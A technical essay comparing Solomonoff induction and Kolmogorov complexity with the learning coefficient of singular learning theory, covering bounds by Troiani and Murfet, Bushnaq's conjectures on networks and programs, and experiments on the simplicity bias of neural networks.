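The two numbers can never be far apart. Fix the cell that the program has reached after n data points, and take any setting w inside it. Every earlier cell also contained w, so at each data point t the log-probability that the program used differs from that of w by at most 1/t². Over the whole string z the difference is at most π²/6. Averaging over the cells gives the probability P(z) that the program prints z, and averaging over the settings gives the evidence Zₙ. Hence

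e^(−π²/6) · Zₙ ≤ P(z) ≤ e^(π²/6) · Zₙ.

The factor is about 5.2, or 2.4 bits, for every string and every n. P(z) is a Riemann sum for Zₙ, which replaces the integral with a sum over small boxes.

By the millionth data point, a run of the example has used 78 random bits to choose its cell, but the model's complexity penalty is only about 10 bits. The predictions depend only on w₁ + w₂, so λ is 1/2 unless that sum is 0 or 2. By the volume law, roughly one cell in a thousand predicts nearly as well as the best one. Each of those cells has weight 2^(−78), but there are about 2⁶⁸ of them, so their total weight is about 2^(−10). M adds up the weights of programs in the same way, which is how a volume can appear in a sum over programs.

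### The bound on M

Let ℓ be the number of bits that the universal machine needs for BayesSampler and the description of the model. Because M dominates the program's distribution,

M(z) ≥ 2^(−ℓ) · e^(−π²/6) · Zₙ,

and therefore

−log M(z) ≤ −log Zₙ + ℓ log 2 + π²/6.

This holds for every string z, however it arose. If the data Xⁿ are n independent draws from a source that meets Watanabe's conditions, his formula for Zₙ turns it into

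−log M(Xⁿ) ≤ n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term.

Program length affects only the bounded term. The λ log n term comes entirely from the model's evidence. Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff's predictor is reliable because of dominance, not a preference for simplicity, and this bound also follows from dominance.

The constant may still be larger than the λ log n term. A model description of 10,000 bits is about 6,900 nats, ten times λ log n for λ = 50 and a million data points.

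Part of the result is older. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) gives a short argument that M does about as well as any computable Bayesian mixture, even if the source is not computable. Rathmanner and Hutter use the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Almost no bias is a computable number, but the mixture over all biases with a uniform prior is easy to compute. It gives a sequence with s 1s and f 0s the probability s!f!/(s + f + 1)!. M's loss therefore exceeds this formula's by at most a constant on every sequence. Anyone who accepted that a model's evidence is computable could have combined this argument with Watanabe's theorem. Troiani and Murfet add an explicit program, a proof that covers singular models and a value for the constant.

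### What the proof assumes

For the inequality between M and Zₙ, the model has to meet five conditions:

- The parameters lie in a closed and bounded set, inside a box whose corners have rational coordinates.
- Each data point is a string of b bits, so there are finitely many outcomes.
- Every setting gives every outcome a probability of at least some fixed η above zero.
- The probabilities change with the parameters at a bounded rate, and a program can compute the bound.
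- A program can compute the outcome probabilities and the prior probability of every cell.

Neural networks with bounded weights and a finite set of outputs will usually satisfy these conditions. ReLU networks can too, because their rate of change can be bounded despite the kinks in the activation. Only the version with λ requires analyticity, which ReLU lacks. Models with Gaussian noise have infinitely many outcomes, so one would have to round their outputs first. The Turing machine codes of Clift and colleagues violate the third condition when the answers are deterministic, but adding the small share of coin flipping used in *Programs as Singularities* would fix this.

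Independence is the most restrictive assumption. The model treats data points as independent given w, so for text a whole chunk has to count as one data point, as in the two-part code. The smallest probability of any chunk is then tiny, so BayesSampler has to use smaller cells, but the total error still stays below π²/6. If the chunks are not independent draws, the inequality between M and Zₙ still holds, but Watanabe's formula may not.

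### Every model gives a bound

M satisfies the inequality for every model that meets the conditions, so only the smallest bound matters. Suppose the data are flips of a fair coin. One model sets the probability of a 1 to 1/2 + w/4, another sets it to 1/2 + ab²/4, and a third has no parameters and fixes it at 1/2. If the parameters range from −1 to 1, the learning coefficients are 1/2, 1/4 and 0. At a million flips the leading penalties are 6.9, 3.5 and 0 nats. All three bounds hold for M, so none of the three coefficients is the complexity of the coin flips.

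The differences can be much larger. For a deep linear network with two 100 × 100 layers and a target matrix of rank one, Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 3,775, a penalty of about 52,000 nats at a million data points. A rank-one matrix of that size has 199 free parameters, so a model containing only rank-one matrices has λ = 99.5 and a penalty of about 1,400 nats. If the outputs are suitably rounded, M satisfies both bounds.

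### Sources with short programs

When the source has a short program, the bound with λ eventually becomes looser than the K(μ) guarantee. For a source with a 500-bit program, the K(μ) guarantee limits M's extra loss to 500 log 2, or 347 nats. For a model that contains the source and has λ = 20, the term λ log n is 276 nats at a million data points, reaches 347 at about 34 million, and is 553 at a trillion.

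This comparison leaves out the description of the model. If the description takes 200 bits, the crossover comes at about 30,000 data points instead. If no setting reproduces the source exactly, the model's bound also gets worse in proportion to n. For example, if the best setting loses 0.001 nats more per data point than the source, the bound is 1,000 nats worse at a million data points.

For other sources, λ gives a much tighter bound. A program that simulates a coin whose bias has a million random binary digits has to contain those digits, so K(μ) is about a million bits and the corresponding bound is about 693,000 nats. The one-parameter coin model has λ = 1/2, and its penalty at a million flips is 6.9 nats. M's predictions need the bias only to the precision that the flips can reveal, which is about ten binary digits after a million flips.

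### When the log n cost is unavoidable

In general, n flips reveal about ½ log₂ n binary digits of the bias. If the digits are random, learning each one adds a bit to M's prediction loss, and no method can reduce this. If the bias is 1/3, the digits follow a rule, and learning more of them adds no loss once M has identified the rule.

Jorma Rissanen proved a general version for regular models in 1984. He showed that a predictor loses at least about (d/2) log n more than the true source, except on a set of parameter settings whose volume shrinks to zero as n grows. His proof is a counting argument. With n data points, we can distinguish settings that differ by about 1/√n, so the parameter space contains about n^(d/2) distinguishable settings. Each produces mostly its own typical datasets. The probabilities a predictor assigns to all datasets add up to at most 1, and splitting them equally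 gives each setting a share of about n^(−d/2), which adds about (d/2) log n to the predictor's loss.

A predictor can favour some settings only by doing worse on others. With two parameters and a million data points, there are about a million distinguishable settings, and splitting probability equally among them adds 13.8 nats of loss for each. A predictor can halve that added loss for at most about a thousand of them. This limit applies to any predictor whose probabilities add up to at most 1, including M.

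Rissanen also assumes that the best-fitting parameters are roughly normally distributed around the true ones, which generally fails at singularities. *The Redundancy of a Computable Code on a Noncomputable Distribution* (Dębowski, 2009) shows without this assumption that, for any computable Bayesian mixture and almost every parameter setting under the prior, no computable code ends up much shorter than the one based on the mixture.

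A similar limit holds for M. If we draw a setting from the prior and then data x from that setting, the average of M(x)/Zₙ(x) is the sum of M(x) over all datasets the same size as x, which is at most 1. M(x) can therefore be more than 100 times the mixture's probability Zₙ(x), a difference of about 4.6 nats, at most 1% of the time.

But "almost every setting" leaves out the settings that matter most in singular learning theory. The model with probability 1/2 + ab²/4 has λ = 1/4 only where a or b is zero, which has prior probability zero. At typical settings λ is 1/2, and M can't avoid an excess log loss of about ½ log n. At the singular settings the coin is fair, and the excess log loss is ¼ log n for the mixture but only a constant for M.

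A learner can exploit such exceptions with an old trick from statistics. To estimate a coin's bias after n tosses, it reports the observed frequency of 1s, unless that frequency lies within n^(−1/4) of 1/2, in which case it reports exactly 1/2. If the coin is fair, the estimate is almost always exact for large n, which beats the usual error of about 1/√n. The trick works for any value that can be written into the estimator. Vovk (2008), in *Superefficiency from the Vantage Point of Computability*, proves that under mild conditions on a one-parameter model, a computable estimator can beat the usual limit only at computable values, of which there are countably many. M in effect gives positive prior weight to every one of these values.

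Murfet considers λ more basic than K because K affects only a constant. These results show that this is true of M if the source's parameters are typical real numbers, but not if the source is computable. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* argues that it is safe to ignore incomputable sources, since finding one in nature would overturn the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that Turing machines can compute whatever any process can. But the coin whose bias has a million random digits is computable too, and on any dataset that anyone could collect it behaves like a coin with a typical real-valued bias. In practice, computability matters less than whether the source's program is shorter than the roughly λ log₂ n bits that a good model would use to learn it.

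## Neural network posteriors as resource-bounded Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's M predicts almost as well as any Bayesian neural network that a program can describe, because the network's predictions are part of what M averages. The converse, that a Bayesian learner over network weights predicts nearly as well as one that averages over programs, would be more surprising because the network learner has no explicit preference for short programs. Lucius Bushnaq has been trying to prove a version of this converse, and *From SLT to AIT* presents his results.

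A network of fixed size cannot match M, since M includes programs that run for arbitrarily long. Bushnaq therefore compares networks with a weaker form of Solomonoff induction, in which every program has limited length, running time and memory.

### Induction over limited programs

The learner receives an input, such as a picture encoded in bits, and predicts a label of 0 or 1. Its hypotheses are all the bit strings of length T. It runs each one as a program on a UTM that has a fixed amount of working memory and always stops after t steps. Each program reads the input and outputs a probability that the label is 1. The learner starts with equal weight on every string, averages their predictions and updates the weights after each label.

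Let μ* be any program that respects the limits, and let C(μ*) be the length of its shortest version. By the counting argument for short programs, μ* has a weight of at least 2^(−C(μ*)) in the mixture, and the general rule for mixtures gives

total loss of the learner ≤ total loss of μ* + C(μ*).

Since every program now stops, a computer could in principle carry out the procedure, but with T = 1,000 it would have to run about 10³⁰¹ programs.

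The true source may need more time or memory than the limits allow, so μ*, the best efficient predictor, may not be the source. If μ* is 5,000 bits long and loses 0.01 bits per label more than the source, then over a million labels the learner loses at most 15,000 bits more than the source, with 5,000 due to the length of μ* and 10,000 due to its inaccuracy. The loss from inaccuracy keeps growing as more data arrive, whereas M's extra loss never exceeds K(μ). The result is useful only if some efficient program predicts the data well. Bushnaq thinks this is often true of real data but says he doesn't know why.

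The programs have to output probabilities for this to work. If they output only 0 or 1, a single mistake would permanently eliminate a program, and noisy data could eliminate every program in a length-limited class.

Switching to another UTM adds the length of an interpreter to the bound, as it does for M. The new machine also needs a constant factor more memory and a time limit of order t log t instead of t.

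### From program length to volume

Bushnaq then replaces the programs with the weights of a neural network. The prior is uniform over a box in which each weight has the same range. He picks a reference setting w* and a tolerance ε, and considers every setting whose log₂-probability for each label is within ε of that of w* on every possible input. He defines C(w*, ε) as the negative log₂ of the fraction of the box that these settings occupy.

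The probability that the learner gives to N labels is the average, over the whole box, of the probabilities that the individual settings give. Leaving out every setting that doesn't agree with w* can only lower this average. Each remaining setting gives the N labels at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* gives them. These settings occupy 2^(−C(w*, ε)) of the box, so the learner's probability is at least the product of all three numbers. Negative logarithms turn this into

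total loss of the learner ≤ total loss of w* + C(w*, ε) + Nε.

As a toy case, suppose a network stays within 0.001 bits of w* whenever 100 particular weights each lie in the right 1/1,024 of their range, whatever values the other weights take. Fixing one weight this precisely takes 10 bits, so C(w*, ε) is 1,000 bits whether the network has 200 weights or a million.

The tolerance adds 10 bits over 10,000 labels but 1,000 bits over a million, so a smaller tolerance works better for a million labels. If the tolerance shrinks in proportion to the range allowed for each weight, the best tolerance at a million labels is about 0.00014. The weights then take about 1,280 bits and the tolerance adds about 144. Bushnaq's bound holds for every w* and every ε, so the best combination gives the tightest bound. It also holds for other priors, such as a Gaussian, with prior probability in place of volume.

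### Worst case and average

The volume that defines λ also consists of settings that perform nearly as well as a good one, but the standard of agreement is different.

| | Volume behind λ | Bushnaq's volume |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of comparison | The true distribution of labels | The reference network w* |
| Measure of disagreement | Average Kullback–Leibler divergence | Largest difference in log-probability |
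| Inputs | The training distribution | Every input the learner might receive |
| Tolerance | About 1/N, as N goes to infinity | Any value, at any N |
| Data for which the error bound holds | Independent draws from the training distribution | Any sequence of inputs |

A model with no inputs is enough to show the difference between the average and the worst case. Suppose a fair coin is modelled as giving a 1 with probability 1/2 + w/4, with a uniform prior on w between −1 and 1. A small w changes the log-probabilities in proportion to w but the average loss in proportion to w². Keeping every log-probability within ε therefore confines w to an interval of width proportional to ε, while keeping the average excess loss below ε allows a width proportional to √ε. At a million flips, Bushnaq's bound gives a penalty of about 20 bits even with the best choice of ε, while λ log₂ n is roughly 10 bits.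 The bound is larger because its proof allows for the full error ε on every label, although errors in opposite directions mostly cancel.

*From SLT to AIT* assumes that C(w*, ε) would usually be smaller than −log₂ V(ε), the corresponding term in singular learning theory. This looks like a slip. If w* is exactly right, any parameter setting that agrees with it to within ε on every input also does so on average, so Bushnaq's volume is smaller and C(w*, ε) is larger.

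He leaves open how C(w*, ε) behaves in real networks. It might grow like λ′ log₂(1/ε) for some number λ′ analogous to the learning coefficient, and samplers like those for the LLC might be able to estimate it. One obstacle is that a batch of data is enough to estimate an average loss, but not to find the largest disagreement over all possible inputs.

### When the inputs change

Bushnaq's example is a classifier that learns from pictures of animals outdoors and then has to label animals indoors. Watanabe's formula for the error on new data doesn't cover this change of distribution. Bushnaq's proof never averages over inputs, so his bound holds for any mixture of outdoor and indoor pictures in any order.

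This generality requires more bits. Suppose that 30 of the 100 weights in the toy case affect only indoor pictures. The volume that defines λ leaves those 30 weights free, and fixing the other 70 takes 700 bits. Bushnaq's volume includes only networks that are also right on indoor pictures, and fixing all 100 weights takes 1,000 bits. If the learner will certainly never receive some inputs, such as pictures above a certain brightness, one can leave them out of the comparison, which may reduce the number of bits.

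The bound limits the learner's total loss but doesn't guarantee that it will be right on the first indoor picture. Suppose networks that go by the background occupy 2^(−300) of the box, while networks that go by the animal occupy 2^(−1000). If both kinds label outdoor pictures perfectly, the posterior favours the background networks by 2⁷⁰⁰ to 1, however many outdoor pictures the learner sees. Suppose the background networks then give the correct label a probability of only 1/4 indoors. They lose two bits per picture, so the animal networks overtake them after 350 indoor pictures. By then the learner has lost about 700 bits indoors, which together with the 300 bits it lost at the start makes up the 1,000 bits that the bound allows.

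The learner recovers only because it keeps receiving correct labels and updating on them. If its developers froze the posterior after the outdoor pictures, it would lose two bits on every indoor picture, and the bound wouldn't apply.

The bound also requires the exact average over all settings. Researchers can instead train a network to imitate a mixture. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) describes a network that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained on the output of random programs with a time limit, so that it learned to approximate Solomonoff induction within a single input sequence. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines how much of the theoretical guarantee such a network keeps. For a source with prior weight w, the error of the exact mixture is at most of order log(1/w). For an approximate predictor with approximation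 error η, the worst-case bound has an extra term, η/w. A source with a tiny weight contributes almost nothing to the mixture, so a predictor can match the mixture closely on average and still do badly on that source. With w = 2^(−100), an η of one billionth makes the extra term about 10²¹, which makes the bound useless.

### Translating between networks and programs

The bounds for programs and for networks have the same form, but this doesn't make the two learners equivalent. A program that is short on a UTM might correspond to a tiny volume of weights, or to none at all. Bushnaq therefore states two conjectures, one for each direction of translation between programs and networks.

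In Conjecture 1, a learner over limited programs predicts nearly as well as any network w*:

loss of the program learner ≤ loss of w* + C(w*, ε) + (length of a program that simulates the architecture) + N(ε + rounding error).

The machine must have enough time and memory to run the network. Bushnaq guesses that something like this is true, and a natural way to try to prove it is to use a program that contains a simulator of the architecture and reads the rest of its code as the digits of the weights. A uniform choice of code then amounts to a uniform choice of weights, up to rounding. The sampler that Troiani and Murfet place inside M works in a similar way, but M has no limits on time or memory, and their theorem concerns data without separate inputs.

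In Conjecture 2, a learner over networks predicts nearly as well as any limited program μ*:

loss of the network learner ≤ loss of μ* + C(μ*) + (cost of making the network simulate the UTM to precision ε) + Nε.

If both were true, replacing programs with networks would be almost like changing the programming language. Bushnaq expects Conjecture 2 to fail for many architectures, because his proof for networks covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials. A uniform prior over polynomial coefficients probably doesn't behave much like one over programs. For the conjecture to hold, an architecture must at least be able to simulate the UTM.

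Some architectures can, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps and read them back, and recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, prove that a transformer with a fixed number of bits can simulate any Turing machine on inputs of any length, if its context window is long enough. Earlier constructions needed more parameters or more precision for longer inputs.

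Bushnaq originally thought that this ability would be enough, but the attempted proof for transformers ran into a storage problem. The network has to store the code of μ* in its weights, and when the code is short, the unused storage has to be free to take any values. One approach is to store each bit in a neuron and switch off unneeded neurons with large negative biases. This leaves the weights a lot of freedom, but not enough, because each bias has to stay strongly negative and the neuron's incoming weights have to be small enough not to overcome it. The resulting bound multiplies the program's length by a factor greater than 1.

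In an early version for weights of limited precision, that factor was very large. Each bit of the program required a number of weights proportional to the width of the transformer's internal vectors, and each weight counted at its full precision. With vectors of 1,000 numbers and 16-bit weights, that is more than 30,000 bits for each bit of the program. Bushnaq called this construction very inefficient and thought a better one could bring the factor down to 1, but he had no proof.

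The early version was part of a sketch meant to show that Bayesian learning on transformers is a form of limited Solomonoff induction. In an edit of 15 December 2025, Bushnaq described the sketch as superseded and full of mistakes. *From SLT to AIT* proves the bounds for limited programs and for networks, but it states the equivalence only as the pair of conjectures.

The question was still open in September 2026. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that wide feedforward networks, which pass information from layer to layer without loops, favour functions that much narrower networks can compute, because those functions occupy disproportionately large regions of the wide network's parameter space. This is a bias towards simplicity, but narrow networks are not the same as short programs, and Ebtekar and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether the bias extends to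 all short programs.

### Murfet's objection

Murfet had objected to the sketch on more general grounds. The rule for mixtures holds for any prior, and K appears in Solomonoff's guarantee only because of the choice of weights. In a continuous class the rule itself changes. Troiani and Murfet quote the classical result for regular models with d parameters, in which the expected extra loss is at most about

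log(1/φ(w₀)) + (d/2) log(n/2π) + ½ log det I(w₀).

Here φ(w₀) is the prior density at the true setting w₀, and I is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the predictions change with the parameters. A prior that favours simple sources can only affect the first term, which doesn't grow with n. For example, making the density at w₀ a thousand times higher reduces the total by about 10 bits, whatever the value of n. In a model with 1,000 parameters, going from a million data points to a trillion adds about 10,000 bits through the second term.

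For regular models, the coefficient of log n is d/2 whatever the source, and the prior term is one of the few places where the source matters, so a focus on K is defensible. Murfet argues that this defence fails for singular models, where the coefficient is λ and depends on the source. He sees no clear reason to care mainly about a constant when the leading term already depends on the source.

He also considered the reply that real weights have finite precision, which makes the class countable. The rule for mixtures then applies, but again it holds for any prior, so it creates no link to K. Finite precision also hardly matters until there are enough data to detect it. By the usual rule, n data points fix a weight to about ½ log₂ n bits, so with evenly spaced 16-bit weights the rounding would become noticeable only after about 2³² (four billion) data points. Murfet compared this with sound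 in a solid, which differential equations describe well although the solid consists of atoms.

Bushnaq replied that a transformer run repeatedly on its own output can favour short programs even under a uniform prior. The bound then contains K multiplied by a factor proportional to the precision of each weight in bits. He expected ½ log n to replace the precision in the continuous limit, so that program length would appear in the leading term, where λ usually does.

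Murfet accepted this but drew a weaker conclusion. Simulating a UTM is only one way for a network to make good predictions, so the argument can only give an upper bound on λ proportional to the program's length. Theorem 4.1 of Clift and colleagues gives a bound of the same form for noisy Turing machine codes. Bushnaq agreed that describing λ as "sort of" K had been misleading, and said that the relation to the learning coefficient was the part of his argument he was least sure of.

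Conjecture 2 is more ambitious than this reply and has a different consequence for λ. It allows C(μ*) bits for the program however much data there is, so only the number of bits needed to simulate the UTM can grow with log N. A weight could achieve this by storing a bit in its sign, for instance, because it then only has to stay on the correct side of zero. A 100-bit program would take 100 bits at any N. If each bit instead required a weight with an exact value, the program would take about 1,000 bits at a million data points and 2,000 at a trillion. If Conjecture 2 held for some architecture, program length would again be a constant term, as Murfet said, but because of the geometry of the weights rather than the prior density.

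### Weight norms and program length

A more definite link to K exists for a different property of networks. Engineers usually train networks with weight decay, which pulls all the weights towards zero. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies transformers that apply the same block of layers in a loop. Each weight is a multiple of some fixed step δ and can't exceed a fixed size. The norm in the theorem is the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to a power p, which is 2 for ordinary weight decay. For a function f that always gives an output, Musat proves that the smallest norm of any such network computing f is approximately

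δ^p × K(f)/log₂ K(f),

and that the ratio of the two sides goes to 1 as K(f) grows.

A nonzero weight adds at least δ^p to the norm, so the smallest norm is essentially a count of nonzero weights. Each can store only a few bits in its value, but many more in its position in a large matrix. A network can therefore encode a program in the pattern of zeros and nonzeros, at about log₂ K bits per nonzero weight. Conversely, a short program can simulate any such network from a list of its nonzero weights, each with an address of about log₂ K bits.

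For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights, while the construction in the proof needs about 375,000. Even at a trillion bits, the construction needs more than twice as many as the formula gives. The two therefore agree closely only for extremely long programs. The work is a preprint, and Musat reports using language models extensively to construct the proofs, which he then checked.

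Under this theorem, a network that minimises its training loss plus a weight-decay penalty compresses the data asymptotically as well as the best hypothesis under a prior proportional to 2^(−K). The penalty's strength has to match the task's complexity, and training has to find the global minimum, though Musat doesn't analyse whether it does. The theorem also gives no information about λ, because it assumes weights with a fixed step and a maximum size, which have only finitely many settings.

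The link to K concerns the single best network, whereas a Bayesian posterior averages over all networks. Musat tried to extend the link to whole priors, with mostly negative results. Giving each function a weight that falls exponentially with its smallest norm doesn't work, because the weights add up to infinity. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity near K, but the weight of each falls only exponentially in K/log₂ K.

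Drawing the weights independently at random, as in a typical prior, causes a different problem. If the expected number of nonzero weights stays finite as the network grows, almost no network ever produces output. If that number goes to infinity, the probability of drawing a network with a small norm goes to zero. Musat leaves open whether these large-norm networks could still induce a sensible prior over programs. Earlier work on networks without loops found closer agreement between priors over weights and priors that favour simple functions.

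## Where the learning coefficient and algorithmic complexity disagree

Bushnaq's conjectures relate network weights to short programs only for architectures that can simulate a universal Turing machine. Singular learning theory also covers many other models, and in some of them λ and K rank the same two functions in opposite orders.

### A lookup table that is cheaper than the identity

Lau and colleagues construct such a model with a single parameter w between 0 and 1. For an input x it predicts

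w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x),

where f₁ is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, and f₂ is a random lookup table. The identity has a very short program. A table with 1,000 random binary entries almost certainly has no program much shorter than 1,000 bits.

If the data come from the identity plus Gaussian noise, the best setting is w = 1. Just below it, 1 − w⁸ is about 8(1 − w), so the excess loss grows with the square of the distance from 1, and λ is 1/2. If the data come from the table instead, the best setting is w = 0. The error is then proportional to w⁸ and the excess loss to w¹⁶, so λ is 1/16. At a million data points, the penalty λ log n is 6.9 nats for the identity and 0.9 for the table.

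If the mean squared difference between the two functions is 1, the settings that match the table with a mean squared error below 0.0001 fill 56% of the interval, while those that match the identity equally well fill 0.13%.

This preference matters most when the functions agree on every training input, because then every w fits equally well and the posterior is the same as the prior. With a uniform prior, the learner's average prediction on a new input gives the identity a weight of one-ninth and the table a weight of eight-ninths.

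λ therefore measures how much information it takes to bring a particular model close to a function. It does not measure the complexity of the task, and another model can reverse the order. The table is still complex, but its entries are part of the model's definition, which λ does not count.

Lau and colleagues call their example contrived. They suggest that the weights in a real network work more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions. They think λ might be independent of the model in some sense for neural networks, but they leave the question open.

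### Skalse's criticism

The example is partly an answer to Joar Skalse, who has worked on generalisation in neural networks and argues that singular learning theory doesn't explain it. A network with 500,000 parameters can fit 50,000 images of handwritten digits in countless ways, most of which would fail on new images. Training usually finds a function that works on new images too, and a theory of generalisation has to explain why. Skalse argues that the answer depends on the parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each setting of the parameters.

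He illustrates the point with a model that has 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

Suppose the only data point is f(1) = 1. The constant function 1 and the function x⁴ both fit it. Most people would guess the constant, but Skalse says the model is biased toward x⁴.

Skalse is right about the preference. If the parameters have a standard normal prior, the constant term, a product of five of them, is typically about 0.04 in size and seldom gets close to 1, while θ₁ often does. But his explanation, that x⁴ has the lower λ, appears to be a slip. Given enough different inputs to determine the polynomial, each of the five coefficients adds 1/2 to λ, whether its true value is 0 or 1, so λ is 5/2 for both functions. The functions differ in the multiplicity m, which is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant, and at a million data points the log log n term favours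 x⁴ by about 10 nats. Skalse's point does hold for λ itself in the model of Lau and colleagues.

Skalse concludes that Watanabe's λ/n formula implies good predictions only relative to the biases built into the model. A model biased toward lookup tables will do well when the functions to be learned are lookup tables. To explain why neural networks succeed on real problems, one must add that their parameter-function maps favour simple functions and that regions with low λ usually contain such functions. Skalse believes both claims, but he thinks that anyone who accepts them no longer needs λ for the explanation.

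### What both sides accept

Murfet separated two questions in his reply. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data points can generalise at all, apart from known gaps such as whether realistic datasets are large enough and how SGD relates to the posterior. He agreed that the theory is far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise on the data people care about. It only turns that question into why λ is low for networks on natural data, which he said he didn't know much about.

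Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism, and he accepted that the reduction to λ was nontrivial. Murfet also conceded that some readers believed the theory had settled the second question.

Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam objected that the theory does not ignore the parameter-function map, since λ already depends on it. This is true, and the map is why λ differs in the model with the lookup table. But the theory takes the map as given and contains no general result that a network's map gives low λ to functions with short programs.

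Some of the theory's defenders look for that missing result in the structure of networks. Consider a neuron with ten input weights and one output weight, in a network that could compute the true function without it. If the output weight is zero, the ten input weights can take any value, so the neuron adds at most 1/2 to λ. A neuron that the network needs can add up to 11/2. Functions that narrower networks can compute should therefore tend to have a lower λ. This argument is specific to networks, as Skalse demands, but like the proof by Buzaglo and colleagues, it concerns width instead of program length.

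Liam Carroll, who wrote the essay *DSLT 2*, called the polynomial example pathological and expected a reasonable correlation between λ and K in practice. Skalse agreed with him about neural networks, but neither offered measurements.

### What random networks compute

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied the parameter-function map directly in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions, nearly all of which the network can express. They drew up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared.

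If every function were equally likely, the same function would almost certainly never have appeared twice. The frequencies were roughly inversely proportional to rank, and the fitted curve gives the most common function a probability of about 1%. When the curve is extended to all functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, of which ten billion samples can show only about ten. Changing the distribution of the parameters had very little effect.

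Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs and measured its complexity with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is low for strings that repeat earlier patterns. All the frequent functions had low complexity. They found a similar correlation when they measured complexity by the size of the smallest Boolean expression for a function, and when they used another measure in a test with a four-layer network that labelled 1,000 photographs.

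They explain the result with a bound that Dingle and colleagues derived from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b).

P(f) is the probability that random parameters produce f, K̃ is a computable stand-in for K, and a and b depend on the map. The bound applies only to maps with short descriptions, so it doesn't cover the model with the built-in lookup table. It doesn't prove that a map is biased, because a map that produced every function equally often would also satisfy it. Because it is only an upper bound, some simple functions may still be rare. For example, Skalse's polynomial map has a short description but seldom produces the constant function 1.

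A correlation of this kind leaves open whether the bias makes networks generalise. To test this, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They used tanh networks with ten layers of 40 neurons, in which a wider spread σ of the initial weights weakens the preference for simple functions. They trained the networks from 1,000 random starts to zero error on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set, and a learner that picked one at random did no better than chance.

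Networks with σ = 1 generalised significantly better on simple targets than networks with σ = 8, but both did badly on very complex targets. The strongly biased networks (σ = 1) typically learned functions simpler than the target, while the weakly biased ones (σ = 8) typically learned more complex functions.

Mingard and colleagues explain the difference by counting functions. The number of functions of complexity K grows like 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and a random network is about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity, which is roughly what happened with σ = 1. With σ = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function, but this did not offset the much larger number of complex functions. Suppose the probability halved only for every two extra bits of complexity. A function of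 complexity 100 would be 2⁴⁰ times less probable than one of complexity 20, but there would be 2⁸⁰ times as many of them, so the network would produce functions of complexity 100 about 10¹² times as often.

In a further test, they discarded every function above a complexity limit. The error was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity. Raising the limit further hardly affected the error of the networks with σ = 1, while the random learner's error grew steadily. A strong enough bias toward simple functions can therefore replace an explicit complexity limit.

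*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), the preprint of the same paper, includes a proof that the simplicity bias disappears in the limit of very chaotic networks, where all functions become equally likely. The bias is therefore less "inbuilt" than the title suggests. Seven-bit functions are also very different from language or images.

These experiments bear on K more directly than on λ. They measure the volume of parameter settings that compute a function after the output has been rounded to 0 or 1, whereas λ measures how fast a volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens. For a network that outputs only 0 or 1, the settings that compute f exactly have a fixed volume, P(f). A Bayesian learner's total log loss on data labelled by f is then at most log₂(1/P(f)) bits, however much data it sees, and λ is 0 for every f with P(f) > 0. If P(f) is about 2^(−K̃(f)), this bound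 is about K̃(f) bits, a constant like the one in Solomonoff's guarantee. The best evidence that networks favour simple functions therefore concerns a constant term, which Watanabe's formula leaves in the remainder.

No published study seems to estimate both λ and K for the same set of functions. A natural test would be to train the seven-input network on many target functions, estimate the LLC for each and plot the estimates against Lempel–Ziv complexity. The labels would need some noise, because with exact labels the network can usually keep lowering its loss by making its weights larger, and so never reaches a minimum. The result would still depend on the sampler's settings and on which regularities the compression method can detect.

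### Choosing a machine and choosing an architecture

K can be rigged in the same way as λ. An ordinary UTM can be wrapped in a new machine that outputs the random lookup table if the first input bit is 0 and passes the remaining bits to the ordinary UTM if it is 1. The new machine is still universal, but the table now has a one-bit program, and the shortest program for anything else is at most one bit longer than before.

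*The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) proves the general version. For any finite set of hypotheses and any choice of relative prior probabilities, some universal language assigns them those probabilities. The same holds after any finite amount of data that all the hypotheses fit. Asking for the simplest language doesn't help, because each language is the simplest by its own standard. It needs no interpreter for itself but needs one for every other language.

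Sterkenburg finds that program length is not essential to the definition of M. Suppose the machine reads flips of a biased coin that lands on 1 three times out of four. A ten-bit program of all 1s then has a probability of about 0.06, and one of all 0s about one in a million, although they are equally long. Under mild conditions, any such computable source of random bits gives exactly the same family of universal predictors as a fair coin. A preference for short programs is therefore only one of several ways to describe the family. There are also sequences on which the predictions of two members of the family never converge.

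Sterkenburg applies this to Mingard and colleagues, who see a qualitative similarity between Solomonoff induction and networks with a simplicity bias. He finds it interesting that a network's prior resembles the one implied by a popular compression method. But he sees little use in calling the network's prior a proxy for the universal prior, since no single universal prior exists. Every computable learner makes restrictive assumptions, and he thinks the useful question is which data those assumptions suit. The experiments with σ fit this view, since the advantage of a strong simplicity bias shrank as the targets became more complex.

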